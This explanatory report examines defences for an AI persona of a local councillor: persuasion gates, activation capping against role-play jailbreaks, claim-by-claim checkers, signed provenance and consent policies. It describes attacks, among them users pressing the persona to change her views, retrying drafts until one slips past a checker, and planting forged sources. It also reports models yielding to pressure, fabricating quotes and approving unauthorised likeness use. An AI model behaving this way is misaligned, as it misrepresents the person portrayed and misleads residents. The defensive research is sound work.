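Here v is one possible answer, and Δ(v) is how strongly the message supports it. The sign ∝ means CORE rescales the results so they add up to 1.

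Suppose Lind's persona assigns a probability of 0.90 that she opposes the congestion charge and 0.10 that she supports it. The odds that she opposes it are 9 to 1, and their natural logarithm, the *log-odds*, is 2.20. A resident sends three messages, each of which pushes the log-odds one unit towards support. If the system accepts them fully, the log-odds fall to −0.80, a 0.31 probability that she opposes the charge. A gate of 0.1 reduces each push to a tenth of a unit, so the log-odds fall only to 1.90, a probability of 0.87.

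| Messages | Gate of 1 | Gate of 0.1 | Gate of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

A small gate only slows the resident down. At a gate of 0.1, 22 such messages would bring the probability just below one half, and a determined lobbyist might well send that many. Complete protection requires never committing at all.

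PERSIST tests the whole system in 1,200 conversations of about 13 turns. Each conversation first establishes what the user prefers, then adds ambiguous hints, and then applies one of the six kinds of pressure. CORE kept to the established preference in 80.8% of the relevant replies, compared with 71.9% for the next-best system. When the user pressed for compliance, CORE avoided blind compliance in 76.4% of replies, compared with 66.1%, so almost a quarter of its replies were still unacceptable.

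Choosing among the three actions accounts for much of the benefit. When Zhang and colleagues removed this step, the share of cases in which the system committed to unsupported claims rose from 11.3% to 22.9%. The step added only 23 milliseconds per turn. All the systems in the main comparison ran on a small, 3-billion-parameter model, so CORE may add less to a larger model that already resists pressure better.

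CORE committed wrongly in 20.9% of cases when the pressure came before it had learned the user's preference, compared with 11.6% when the pressure came afterwards. A persona would face the same difficulty on topics like school closures, where nothing in the record contradicts a false claim.

The bigger obstacle to using CORE for a persona is that the user is not describing his own views. An assistant's user is the authority on his own preferences, so CORE rightly accepts a clear statement of a lasting change as soon as he makes it. A resident has no such authority over Lind's preferences. If he falsely says that she has changed her position for good, CORE is more likely to accept the change the more clearly and confidently he says it.

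A persona therefore needs a stricter rule. For its views to stay frozen until Lind updates them, the gate must always be 0 for anything a user says about her. The persona could still commit to what residents say about themselves, such as which street they live on. This rule would also keep one visitor's argument out of the memory the persona uses with the next visitor.

A resident can still influence the next answer when Lind's stored belief is locked, because CORE's reply generator uses the conversation as well as the belief.

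### Steering the model's internal activity

While a model writes, it produces large sets of internal numbers called *activations*. Researchers can look for patterns in them that go with a particular character, and push the activations towards or away from those patterns.

*The Assistant Axis* identifies a direction in a model's activations, and the model's position along it indicates how much the model is behaving like its default assistant. To find this direction, the researchers recorded activations while three open models played 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and while the models answered the same questions without playing a role. They then subtracted the average for the roles from the average for the default assistant.

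They then used the direction to hold the model in place, a method they call *activation capping*. Despite the name, it sets a minimum:

h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the set of activations, v is the direction, and h·v is the model's position along it. The minimum, τ, is roughly the assistant's usual position. Suppose v has length 1 and τ is 5. If the model's position falls to 3, the formula raises it by 2, back to 5. If the position is already 5 or above, the formula leaves it unchanged.

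The researchers applied capping to Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B and tested it with 1,100 prompts that told the model to become a character who would help with something harmful. Without capping, such prompts succeeded 65% to 89% of the time across the study's three models. Capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering scores in instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. In one longer conversation, the capped Qwen still agreed to play a broker of inside information, but it refused the user's requests or suggested legal alternatives.

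Capping might have helped with a persona like CarynAI, which went along with users' sexual aggression. It is much less suited to preserving Lind's position on the congestion charge, because the axis measures distance from the default assistant, not from Lind. The assistant's end of the axis is associated with roles such as reviewer and consultant, and in Llama the traits closest to it included patient, diplomatic and supportive. Pulling a blunt councillor's persona in that direction would probably soften her objections and introduce the model's own leanings on congestion charges.

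Position on the axis also does not identify which character the model has moved to. The angel and the demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon was more likely to give harmful answers. A Lind who opposes the charge and a Lind who supports it could also be equally far from the assistant. The researchers' test would also count a courteous, well-argued paragraph in favour of the charge as harmless, even though it would misrepresent her view.

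*Many Are My Names* (2026) gives another reason for caution. The internal features it examines were mostly near-inactive when a model acted as an assistant, more active when the model played a role, and far more active when it told a story. This suggests that role-play relies partly on the same mechanisms as storytelling. If so, pushing a model away from those mechanisms could weaken a faithful persona as well as an unfaithful one.

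Ordinary questions can also pull a persona towards the default assistant. In the conversation with the broker, the uncapped model moved back towards the default assistant after the user asked for several practical explanations. It then refused a request about a fake passport in half of the replays. This is good for safety, but a resident who asks Lind's persona a series of practical questions about planning forms might end up getting answers from a general assistant under her name. An operator who monitors the axis should watch for movement in both directions.

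*Persona vectors* are more specific, since each is a direction derived from the description of a single trait, such as sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. *The Assistant Axis* credits Chen and colleagues with introducing them. They used the vectors to monitor and steer a model's traits and to detect when fine-tuning had shifted those traits. They also proposed steering during training to prevent such shifts.

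A sycophancy vector seems better suited to a persona than the Assistant Axis, since in principle it could make Lind's persona less eager to agree without making it less like her. However, it would not supply her views. A developer could look for a direction that represents Lind herself, but a single direction is unlikely to capture dozens of separate positions, some of them conditional. *The Assistant Axis* leaves richer profiles of preferences and values to future work.

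These methods also require access to the model's activations, so an office that rents a closed model can't cap or steer them unless the supplier offers this as a service. The three models in the study were open, well below the most capable of their time, and did not use step-by-step reasoning.

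## Can each statement be checked before it is sent?

An operator who rents a closed model can't adjust its activations, but can hold back each answer until separate software, a *checker*, has compared it with the subject's record. A checker works with any model, and it works regardless of why a statement is false. For example, a claim that Mara Lind supports a congestion charge conflicts with her votes, whether the model made it because a search failed or because a resident kept pressing.

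A model still needs a checker even when it has been given the right documents. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites an October 2026 leaderboard that tests how often models add unsupported claims when they summarise a document. The newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had error rates between 6.5% and 19.2%.

### From draft to verdict

Suppose a resident asks Lind's persona about housing, traffic and schools. The model writes a draft, which the resident doesn't see yet. A second program splits the draft into claims about Lind's views and rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone. For example, it changes "Yes, I would" to "Lind would introduce a congestion charge".

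Models are good at extracting the claims in an answer. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers read 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. Only one claim misreported the answer, though another 13 made no sense without the surrounding text.

The software then searches the source record for dated passages on each claim, including later ones in which Lind may have withdrawn a position. A judge, usually another language model, compares the claim with the passages and chooses one of three verdicts.

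| Claim in the draft | What the search finds | Verdict | What the software does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lind supports denser housing near a railway station if a quarter of the flats have below-market rents | A recent speech with both conditions | Supported | Sends the claim |
| Lind would introduce a congestion charge | Her vote against one | Contradicted | Deletes the claim and has the model answer again from the vote |
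| Lind would keep every school open | Nothing about school closures | Not covered | Replies that it has no recorded position and refers the question to her office |

The software can also soften a claim that slightly overstates the record. If Lind has said she has "some doubts" about a tower and the model drafts a reply saying she will vote against it, the software can replace that with her own words.

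If the evidence is silent on a claim, the judge must not count the claim as either supported or refuted. *LLMpedia* (2026), which fact-checks encyclopedic knowledge drawn from a language model, allows a verdict of "refuted" only if the evidence contains an explicit statement incompatible with the claim. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) counts a claim as supported only if all its parts are, so "Lind wants denser housing and cheaper parking" does not count as supported if she has never mentioned parking.

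Judges don't always follow such rules. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tested several checking procedures on 300 real-world claims, with only unrelated passages as evidence. The procedures still reached a definite verdict on 7% to 14% of the claims. The models may have drawn on their training for some of these answers. A persona's checker that did this would treat the model's general impression of Lind as if it were her record.

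### An early checker for role-play

*Mitigating Hallucination in Fictional Character Role-Play* (Sadeq, Xie and colleagues, 2024) applies this approach to fictional characters with RoleFact, one of the defences in the RoleBreak test. A model drafts a reply in character, splits it into small facts and compares each fact with passages from the script. Facts that the passages support stay in the reply.

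The software checked the other facts again by asking the model several times whether the story supported each one. It kept a fact if at least 60% of the answers were yes. The model then rewrote the reply without the rejected facts.

The researchers assembled more than 2,000 characters and 72,000 interviews. The interviews included 18,000 adversarial questions, many of them meant to draw characters into other stories. One question to Anakin Skywalker, from *Star Wars*, was how his friendship with Spock, from *Star Trek*, had influenced him. The ordinary persona praised Spock as a wise mentor, while the RoleFact version denied any involvement with him.

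On the adversarial questions, RoleFact raised the share of supported facts in GPT-3.5's replies from 61% to 72%. In interviews about particular scenes, it also cut references to later events from 26.5 to 14.7 per 100 replies.

A stricter version, without the second chance, reached only 65% on the adversarial questions. Its replies averaged 2.8 supported facts, compared with RoleFact's 3.7, and human raters thought they sounded less like the character.

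Lind's office should still choose the strict version. A model's training data probably includes far less about one councillor than about Harry Potter. If the model answers six times out of ten that Lind would save the schools, it may only be repeating the same guess about politicians. However, the strict version depends entirely on the search, and Sadeq and colleagues found that retrieving more than five passages could make the answers less accurate.

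### Why most alarms are false

Suppose Lind's persona makes 10,000 statements about her views, and 100 of them are divergent. A checker catches 90% of the divergent statements and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It catches 90 divergent statements and misses 10, but it also flags 495 of the 9,900 faithful ones. Only 90 of its 585 flags are correct, or about 15%.

Most alarms are false because faithful statements outnumber divergent ones by 99 to 1, and wrongly flagging even a small share of the faithful ones produces many alarms. This *base-rate problem* is worse for published checkers than for the checker in this example.

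Hobbs and Hinson used 29,320 claims from 11 datasets to test a system that combines the judgments of three models. Averaged over the datasets, it kept 81.9% of supported claims and caught 77.2% of unsupported ones, matching the best published checker. On RAGTruth, the largest dataset, it kept 84.9% and caught 90.8%. Both are founders of the company that sells the system, but they have released its verdicts so that others can recompute the scores.

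The table applies these rates to the same 10,000 statements.

| Checker | Divergences caught | Divergences missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 90 | 10 | 495 | 15% |
| Hobbs and Hinson, RAGTruth rates | 91 | 9 | 1,495 | 6% |
| Hobbs and Hinson, average rates | 77 | 23 | 1,792 | 4% |

A checker could do better on Lind's record, which is smaller and more uniform than these datasets. The result also depends on the assumption that only 1% of statements are divergent. In RAGTruth, about 8% of the claims were unsupported, and roughly a third of the system's alarms were right. A persona that often guesses would also produce a higher share of correct alarms, but only because more of its statements would be divergent.

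Lind's staff can't read 585 flagged statements to find 90 real problems. If the software rewrites or withholds every flagged statement, residents lose 5% of all faithful statements. That loss seems tolerable for a public persona. Staff could then review only the contradicted claims and the questions that residents ask most often.

Adding a second checker helps only if it makes different mistakes. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) ran two checkers on the same 2,000 claims from an AI search tool. One flagged 28.8% of the claims, the other flagged 11.0%, and both flagged the same 8.7%. Acting only when both agree would reduce false alarms, but would also let through every divergence that only one of them catches.

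Two checkers built on the same model may make the same mistakes. In an earlier experiment by Pavlíček and colleagues, a single judge and a more elaborate procedure used the same model, and the judge was wrong about all 22 claims that the procedure got wrong.

A larger model is not necessarily a better judge. In the main experiment, with the relevant evidence supplied, a 9-billion-parameter judge was right on 186 of 300 claims, and a 27-billion-parameter judge from the same family was right on 156. The larger one answered "not enough information" much more often, which is the safer mistake for a persona.

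### Scale and repeated attempts

If a persona as busy as Lennybot, with about 100 conversations a day, made ten statements about its subject in each, it would make about 1,000 such statements a day. The checker in the example misses ten divergences in every 10,000 statements, so it would let through about one a day. Most would go unnoticed, but any of them could be reported in a newspaper.

A user who wants a divergent answer can also keep trying. If 1 in 20 drafts diverges, the user needs 14 attempts for a better than even chance of getting one. A checker that stops 90% of divergent drafts raises that number to 139. That would discourage most people, but a simple program could make that many attempts quickly.

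If the user has already persuaded the persona, so that every draft is divergent, the chance that at least one gets past the checker exceeds 50% after seven drafts. At the average rate for Hobbs and Hinson's system, it exceeds 50% after three. These figures assume that each attempt is independent, but a user who finds a wording that gets past the checker can probably use it again.

However, the failed attempts leave evidence. An operator can count the contradicted drafts in each conversation and, after the third or fourth, end the conversation or switch to fixed answers. This won't stop someone who opens many accounts, but they will have to do more work to keep trying.

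### Getting the persona to abstain

If the judge finds that the record doesn't cover a question, the persona should say so. Models often fail to do this even when they recognise the limit. *CHARM* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested models playing 40 real and fictional characters. In one run, the models had to say whether their character would know about something outside the character's time or world. In another, they had to answer a factual question about the same thing, with "I cannot answer that question" as one of the choices.

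GPT-5.5 recognised the limit in 86.9% of cases but abstained in only 45.2%. Gemini 3.5 Flash did better, recognising it in 94.0% and abstaining in 64.4%. *Concept Incongruence* (2025) found similar inconsistency when models played dead people and were asked about events after those people's deaths. In some answers, the model first admitted its knowledge was limited and then answered anyway.

Keeping forbidden information away from the model works better than telling the model not to use it. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, wrote scenes containing a fact that the character could not have heard, seen or understood. On average, eleven open models used the hidden fact 60.7 percentage points more often than guessing would explain, although most of them could correctly state what the character had perceived. When software replaced the hidden event with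 what the character could observe, this excess fell to zero.

Five of the six proprietary models that Zhang tested rarely used hidden facts. But changing the input's layout and wording raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate from 0 to 21 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5's from 0.5 to 13. An operator who tests only one prompt format could miss the problem.

This matters for the text in which Lind tells party colleagues that she would accept flats further from a station. An instruction not to mention the text might fail, so a persona that talks to residents should never receive it. *Staying In Character* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory that withholds facts in this way from simulated characters from eight novels. Each fact is tagged with the characters who could know it. In a test of 4,386 questions, characters using ordinary retrieval from the whole book correctly refused only 10.0%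 of the questions they shouldn't have been able to answer. With the tagged memory, they refused 81.2% of those questions and correctly answered 68.1% of the ones they should have been able to answer. Lind's office could tag each passage with the audience she meant it for.

The operator can also have ordinary code, instead of the model, decide when to abstain. In *PassiveQA* (2026), the code determines why the system can't answer, and the model only puts that reason into words. The code distinguishes between a topic that is missing from the record and one that the record covers, but not in enough detail to answer the question. Lind's persona could then tell a resident that it has no record of Lind's views on school closures, or that Lind has discussed bus fares but not the route the resident asked about.

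### Invented quotations

In February 2026, the technology site Ars Technica retracted an article containing quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to a real person, according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*. That person wrote that the quotations "never existed", in a statement that Techdirt reproduced. Ars Technica later fired the reporter, according to OECD's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI-Generated Fabricated Quotes Published* (2026).

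A persona could do the same to Lind, but this is one of the easier failures to prevent. Ordinary software can search the record for the exact words and, if they aren't there, remove the quotation marks or the whole sentence.

Partly real quotations are harder to detect. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) examined 100 fabricated citations in papers from a leading AI conference. Two-thirds were entirely invented, and a simple search would expose them, but 27 mixed real and false details. A persona might similarly attach Lind's real words to the wrong year or proposal, so the software has to check the date and subject as well as the words.

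Even an exact quotation can mislead if it leaves out context. The sentence containing "I would support this tower" may continue "if it were half the height". Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Interpretability Analysis of Quotation Errors by Large Language Models*, trained models to detect where scholarly writing misreports its sources, using the full text of the cited works. The judge that checks a persona's statements likewise needs the paragraph around each quotation.

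### What claim-by-claim checking misses

A draft that leaves out Lind's conditions on housing will still pass many checkers. An operator can reduce such omissions by storing each position with its conditions and testing whether the draft includes them. Small errors in otherwise accurate text are hard to catch, even for good checkers. On news summaries that were mostly right, Hobbs and Hinson's system caught 33 of 57 unsupported claims, and one of its component models alone caught 21.

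An answer can mislead through selective emphasis even if every claim in it is true. The persona might give five accurate sentences about cleaner air in cities with congestion charges, then briefly mention that Lind voted against such a charge. Every claim would pass, but a resident would probably think she was in favour. To catch this, a judge would have to compare the whole answer with how Lind usually presents the subject.

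Implied views are even harder to check. If a journalist asks whether Lind will back the charge after the election and the persona replies "Wait and see", the draft contains no claim about her views, but the journalist can still build a story on what it implies. Irony in the record can also mislead the checker. If Lind once told a meeting that she would "just love" to charge nurses for driving to work, a judge that takes the remark literally could cite it as evidence that she supports the charge.

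A judge that reads the whole conversation is exposed to the same false evidence as the persona. Pavlíček and colleagues cite research in which a judging model's score moved towards a score already in its context, even when it was told to ignore that score. They therefore hid the other models' conclusions from their auditing model. A persona's judge should similarly see only the claim and the record. But the program that splits the draft needs the resident's question to interpret "Yes, I would", so a misleading question can still distort the claim.

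Checking also takes time. The procedures that Pavlíček and colleagues tested took 18 to 299 seconds per claim on a single machine. Commercial services should be much faster, but callers notice even a short silence, and a voice persona can't take back a sentence it has spoken. The operator can delay each sentence until it passes the check, or limit the voice version to answers that Lind's office has approved in advance.

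Finally, someone can share only part of a correct answer. "If I supported a congestion charge, I would exempt nurses" is accurate in a reply that first says Lind opposes the charge, but a clip can start at "I would exempt nurses". The software can make this harder by rejecting sentences that would mislead on their own, but it can't prevent someone from cutting a sentence in half.

### Planted and altered sources

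A checker is only as reliable as the record it checks against. If a campaigner gets a forged interview into Lind's record, the checker will mark the false position as supported. It may also flag faithful drafts as contradicted, causing the software to rewrite them to match the forgery.

Asking a model to spot the forgery is not a good solution. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026) showed four models individual news passages and asked whether each was fabricated. The models flagged 98% of the fake articles, but also 46% of the genuine passages. A filter with that error rate could remove nearly half of Lind's real speeches. When the researchers fed a fake article to a forecasting system, the system gave the invented event as the reason for its forecast.

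It is safer to control who can add to the record, and to keep web pages, visitors' messages and the persona's own past answers out of it. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) proposes labelling each entry with who recorded it, whom it quotes, when the event happened and which earlier entries it came from. The label should also identify the entry as an observation, a quotation, an interpretation or model-generated text. The person who vouches for the entry then adds a *digital signature*, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone with the matching public key can check.

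A valid signature shows that the keyholder approved exactly this text and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the text is true. If Lind's assistant mishears a speech and signs the transcript, the signature is valid even though the transcript is wrong. Readers must also trust the assistant for the date, unless an independent service recorded when it received the entry. A statement that Lind signed herself is much better evidence of her position, but she may have changed her mind since signing it.

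Signatures on individual entries also don't show whether an entry is missing. Somebody could delete Lind's withdrawal of the four-storey limit and leave her original article, with its valid signature, in place. Alpay and Alpay therefore add a log to which people can only append entries. Anyone who has kept an earlier summary of the log can detect that an entry has disappeared, but can't use the log to find a speech that nobody recorded.

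Repetition can make a planted claim look better supported than it is. If five websites copy one forged interview, a search returns five passages that agree. Alpay and Alpay's system traces copies back to their source and counts them once, but only if whoever recorded them noted where they came from.

They also ran a small test of whether labels are enough. A model answered yes-or-no questions about 32 invented cases, each asked twice with the answer options in a different order. With clearly labelled records, it got 45 of 64 answers right. After the researchers added five copies of a false summary to each case, labelled as an assistant's work, it got 32 right, no better than chance. When software removed the summaries before they reached the model, the score necessarily stayed at 45 because the input was the same as before.

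The model was very small by current standards, and its answers often changed with the order of the options, so larger models may use labels better. But the result fits Zhang's finding that information is safest when the model never receives it.

None of these measures protects Lind from the people who control them. Anyone who holds a signing key or can change the checker's rules can get a false position past the check, and for most personas that is the operator.

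## What may the operator make the persona say, and who enforces it?

The defences described so far protect a persona from its users and from outsiders who tamper with its sources, but they don't restrict the operator. If the operator of Mara Lind's persona adds a line to the system prompt saying that she now supports a congestion charge, the model will present that as her position. Training the model to rank instructions makes this worse, because a model that keeps following its system prompt under pressure will do so even when the prompt is false.

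Operators need some freedom to adjust a persona. Lind probably wouldn't object if her office shortened the persona's answers, had it reply in Polish or kept it off a sensitive topic before a council vote, but she would object if the office gave it a new opinion or dropped one of her conditions on housing. Her permission has to spell out which changes are allowed, and it protects her only if someone besides the operator can read it and act on it.

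### Writing down what the subject permits

Ren (2026), in *Consent as Continuing Governance*, argues that permission to use someone's likeness should be a set of limits that stay attached to every later use, instead of a single event when the person signs. Ren proposes five controls, each with a test. For Lind's persona, the tests might look like this:

| Control | What it requires | A test on Lind's persona |
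|---|---|---|
| Scope | Every use fits the permitted purpose, channel, period and form | Ask about her party's leadership contest, which the persona should decline to discuss |
| Provenance | The operator can trace material to a recorded origin | Add proof of where a clip came from, which should not change whether the operator may use it |
| Attribution | People downstream learn that AI made the content and who holds the rights | Look for the notice on each answer |
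| Settlement | Usage records match the agreed terms and payments | Compare the number of conversations with the invoice |
| Revocation | The subject can narrow or withdraw permission, with a defined effect | Withdraw permission, after which the next request should fail |

Ren calls the framework a design hypothesis and tested only scope, provenance and revocation. All five controls concern how a likeness is used, so a persona could pass every test and still misstate Lind's views. For example, it could keep to text and council business, operate before her term ends and display a clear AI notice, yet wrongly tell a resident that she would introduce a congestion charge. Her permission therefore also needs to limit the views the persona presents as hers to those in a record she has approved.

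The status of the permission also needs to be recorded. The licence records in Ren's experiment include who granted permission, for what purpose and between which dates, and whether the person has withdrawn it. They also distinguish a refusal from a missing record. If Lind has never heard of a company that wants to build her avatar, the company should ask her. If she has already refused, it should stop asking and shouldn't assume from her silence since then that she has changed her mind.

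An operator needs new permission to use a persona for a new purpose. Bonagiri and colleagues imagine a clinic that models a patient, Diego, to simulate how he might respond to treatment. They argue that the clinic should need renewed consent and a fresh review before anyone uses the same model to classify him as an insurance risk. Lind's party might likewise want to test campaign messages on her persona. The persona would say nothing false about her, but she agreed to its use for helping residents, and her party would be using the results to manage her.

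### Expiry and withdrawal

Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, doubt that ordinary consent can work for generative AI. Consent normally assumes that people can foresee what they are agreeing to and can later withdraw their agreement. They give the example of a voice actor who records speech for audiobooks. A model trained on the recordings could make that voice deliver hate speech, endorse a politician or give financial advice, and nobody could list every such use in advance.

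This is a strong argument against an open-ended licence but a weaker one against a narrow licence, because Lind can forbid any opinion she hasn't approved without foreseeing every sentence. The checkers that enforce such a ban are imperfect, though, so agreeing to the persona would still mean accepting some risk of error.

The second problem Pistilli and Trevelin raise is withdrawing consent, which people can do at any time under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. They think developers very probably fail to honour this right in practice. Once personal data have shaped a model's parameters, removing their influence is technically hard and may require retraining the model.

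How easily a persona can be withdrawn depends on how the operator built it. An office that used only a system prompt and retrieval can remove both in minutes. If it fine-tuned a separate copy of a model on Lind's speeches, it can delete that copy. But the supplier's base model may have learned about her from public web pages, in which case it will still be able to imitate her after the official persona is gone.

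Withdrawal also requires the operator to cooperate. Caryn Marjorie moved her persona to a second company, but the first company kept its own version running. A contract should specify how quickly the persona stops answering after withdrawal, who deletes the voice model and the fine-tuned copy, and what happens to conversations that users have saved.

An expiry date is more dependable because nobody has to deliver a message for it to take effect. Lind could grant permission for one month at a time and renew it with a signature. If she fell out with the operator, became seriously ill or died, the permission would lapse by itself. The persona would also go silent whenever she forgot to renew the permission, but that seems acceptable when it speaks in a living politician's name.

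### A permission that conversation cannot change

Suppose Lind's archive includes a weary message to a colleague: "Fine, let the thing talk about the leadership contest." If the model takes her permissions from the same text as her opinions, it might treat this remark as authorisation. A visitor could get the same result by claiming she had agreed.

Alpay and Alpay, who proposed signing entries in a personal archive, also propose keeping the owner's policy in a separate document outside the archive. The owner uses a secret key to sign the policy, which contains a version number, the permitted purposes, the rules, the limits on disclosure and a digital fingerprint of the previous version. A diary entry such as "I should agree" can record a wish, but it can't change the policy, even if it sounds like an instruction.

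For Lind, this would work as follows:

1. Version 3 of her policy lets the persona discuss all council business.
2. She decides to exclude transport, and signs version 4.
3. The software checks her signature and confirms that version 4 follows the version it already holds.
4. It then applies version 4. Version 3 stays in the archive as history, but gives no permission.
5. If someone later submits version 3 again, the software rejects it as out of date.

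Alpay and Alpay prove that, under their assumptions, an attacker could change the active policy without the owner only by forging a signature or by finding two different texts with the same fingerprint. Modern cryptography makes both practically impossible. But the assumptions are demanding, because the owner's key must be safe and the software must check every policy correctly. The proof doesn't cover an owner who signs under pressure or because somebody has deceived her.

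The signing key should therefore belong to Lind, not the operator. But an operator who controls the software can skip the check, so Lind also needs proof of what the server is running.

Fully excluding a document from the persona's view is also hard. Alpay and Alpay prove that excluded text cannot affect an answer if every step leading to that answer depends only on permitted material, but an ordinary system may not meet this condition. If the search engine uses Lind's private messages to decide which public speeches to retrieve, those messages can still influence the answer. The same is true if the operator fine-tuned the model on them before she excluded them.

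The evidence for the design is thin. Alpay and Alpay tested invented cases in a small experiment but never ran the signature check. Their experiment suggests that a label inside the prompt is a poor substitute for a separate gate, since adding one false summary, correctly labelled as an assistant's work, changed 19 of the model's 64 answers. About half of the cases were about permission to register someone or disclose information, and the others about who had said something or when.

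### Do models respect a recorded permission?

Ren tested whether deployed AI systems take account of such records. In November 2026, Ren ran 1,014 trials on ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Qwen and Kimi, using images of Ren's own face. In each trial, a fictional company's marketing team wanted to use the image in either a printed conference programme or a paid advertisement for a skincare product. In four versions of the prompt, a licence record showed that permission had been granted, refused, withdrawn or granted only for the other purpose. In the other two versions, the record was missing, and in one of these the requester claimed to have verbal permission.

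In most trials, the prompt also stated a rule that a real person's likeness may be used only with that person's valid authorisation for the purpose. The system had to allow the use, block it or ask for verification. In the first and third of Ren's experiments, the systems allowed the use in none of the 540 runs that lacked valid authorisation. They also allowed all 60 authorised requests in the main set, so they were not refusing everything.

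When the record of permission was missing or the permission was only verbal, ChatGPT asked for verification in 23 of 24 runs, while Kimi did so in five and mostly blocked the request. Both responses protect the subject, but asking for verification gives an honest operator a way to obtain consent.

In another set of trials, Ren left out the rule and asked for an advertising brief and caption, with the licence record shown for reference. The systems complied in 12 of 75 runs without valid authorisation. ChatGPT accounted for nine of these and added a caveat about the licence each time, but a caveat does little for the subject once the advertisement is finished.

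All 12 came from the 45 runs with a missing record, a licence for another purpose or a claim of verbal consent, and none from the 30 in which the person had refused or withdrawn permission. This gives subjects a reason to record a refusal instead of relying on the absence of permission, although the numbers are small and one system accounts for most of them.

The second experiment restored the rule and revealed a stranger weakness. Ren added a provenance record that listed a camera as the source of the photograph and an AI model as the source of an AI-generated portrait of the same person.

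| Situation, with the rule stated | Approvals |
|---|---|
| No licence, no provenance record | 0 of 29 |
| No licence, provenance record added | 5 of 30 |
| No licence, provenance record also names the requester as the file's copyright holder | 8 of 30 |
| Refusal on record, provenance record added | 0 of 30 |

All 13 false approvals involved the AI-generated portrait, which appeared in only half of the runs. The portrait was recognisably Ren, but the systems approved its use on the grounds that an AI-generated image showed no real person and so needed nobody's permission. In nine of the 13 cases, the system marked the use as "not authorized" and approved it in the same answer.

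Muse made much the same mistake with its "fictional" Vanniall. Ren recommends that a likeness policy explicitly cover AI-generated and edited depictions of identifiable people. A policy for personas should also cover fictional and hypothetical versions that use the subject's identity.

Ren's study tested images and decisions about using them, not the views a persona expresses in conversation. It used one person's face, one AI-generated portrait and three runs for each combination, so it shows that the mistake happens but not how often. Ren also has a commercial project on licensing artists' likenesses. The study's records were tidy, and nobody argued over twenty messages that a refusal was out of date. Since personas can drift or give way under that sort of pressure, Lind's office should have ordinary code check her permission before each answer rather than leave the decision to the model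 talking to the resident.

### Who can refuse to run the persona

A permission is easiest to enforce through the operator, which already handles every question and answer. This approach works well against carelessness. When Meta relaxed its rules on romantic role-play, for example, a separate permission attached to each licensed actor's voice could have blocked the change for those voices. But it wouldn't stop an operator determined to ignore the permission.

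A platform that lets customers publish their own personas can check the operator. It could refuse to publish a persona under a real person's name until that person gives signed permission, and suspend the persona when the permission ends. Some consumer products have offered part of this. When OpenAI launched its video app Sora in September 2025, it promised people who lent their likeness that they could choose who used it, withdraw access and remove any video that included it. Those controls covered appearance in videos, which is easier to police than opinions in a private chat.

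The platform may have the wrong incentives, or may itself be the operator. A Meta employee built the Taylor Swift chatbot on Meta's platform, and Grammarly's owner chose the experts whose names it used.

The model's supplier has the widest reach, since one supplier may serve thousands of operators. It can forbid impersonation in its terms, train its models to refuse, or close an operator's account. OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, barred using someone's likeness without consent in ways that could confuse people about what was authentic. That rule arguably doesn't cover a clearly labelled persona that gives Lind an opinion she doesn't hold, since nobody would be confused about its authenticity. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a person who is portrayed but absent from the conversation also has no say over the persona's instructions.

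Suppliers also have little evidence of what a person has agreed to. If an operator writes in the system prompt that Lind has agreed to everything, the model can't check with her. The supplier could demand a signed permission, but it would then have to verify that the right Mara Lind had signed it and decide whether a student rehearsing for a debate needs one too. An operator who dislikes the supplier's rules can download an open model and run it privately, where no supplier sees the conversations.

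### What contracts and laws cover

A contract can be much more specific about views than replica laws are. Lind could forbid the operator to let the persona take any position outside her approved record, require the operator to correct errors within a day, and claim damages if it doesn't. But a contract binds only those who sign it, so it gives her no claim against a stranger who builds a persona from her public speeches.

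Performers can negotiate through a union, but most councillors, writers and private citizens have no equivalent. Besides its video game contract, the performers' union SAG-AFTRA has made agreements with the voice companies Replica Studios and Narrativ. These agreements mainly cover whether a company may use an actor's voice, and on what terms. Actors can opt in or out and have some say over how the companies use their voices, but Pistilli and Trevelin consider it unclear how much this protects them.

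State laws also focus on likeness and labels. California's Assembly Bill 2602, which applies to new performances since January 2025, makes a contract term on digital replicas unenforceable if the replica would do work the person would otherwise have done in person, the contract doesn't describe the intended uses reasonably specifically, and the person had neither a lawyer nor a union in the negotiation. A companion law, Assembly Bill 1836, requires the consent of a dead celebrity's estate for certain replicas in films and recordings, but neither law requires the replica's opinions to be accurate.

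New York has required advertisers to disclose "synthetic performers" since June 2026. Ren points out that this category excludes digital humans recognisable as real people, so it would not include an avatar of Lind.

In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious. It also requires machine-readable marks on certain AI-generated content and disclosure of deepfakes, as Ren notes. An operator could comply fully with these rules while its persona told every resident that Lind supported a congestion charge.

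The GDPR comes closer to the problem because it gives people rights to correct and erase data about themselves. Bonagiri and colleagues want to extend these rights to models of a person's mind. Lind might use the right of correction to change a stored entry that says she supports the charge. It would be harder to use against an answer that the model composes once and nobody keeps. The GDPR also doesn't cover data about people who have died.

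Defamation law deals directly with false statements, but usually only those that damage a living person's reputation. Falsely saying that a councillor favours an ordinary transport policy might mislead thousands of voters without meeting that test.

| Rule | What it mainly governs | Does it reach a false view from a licensed, labelled persona? |
|---|---|---|
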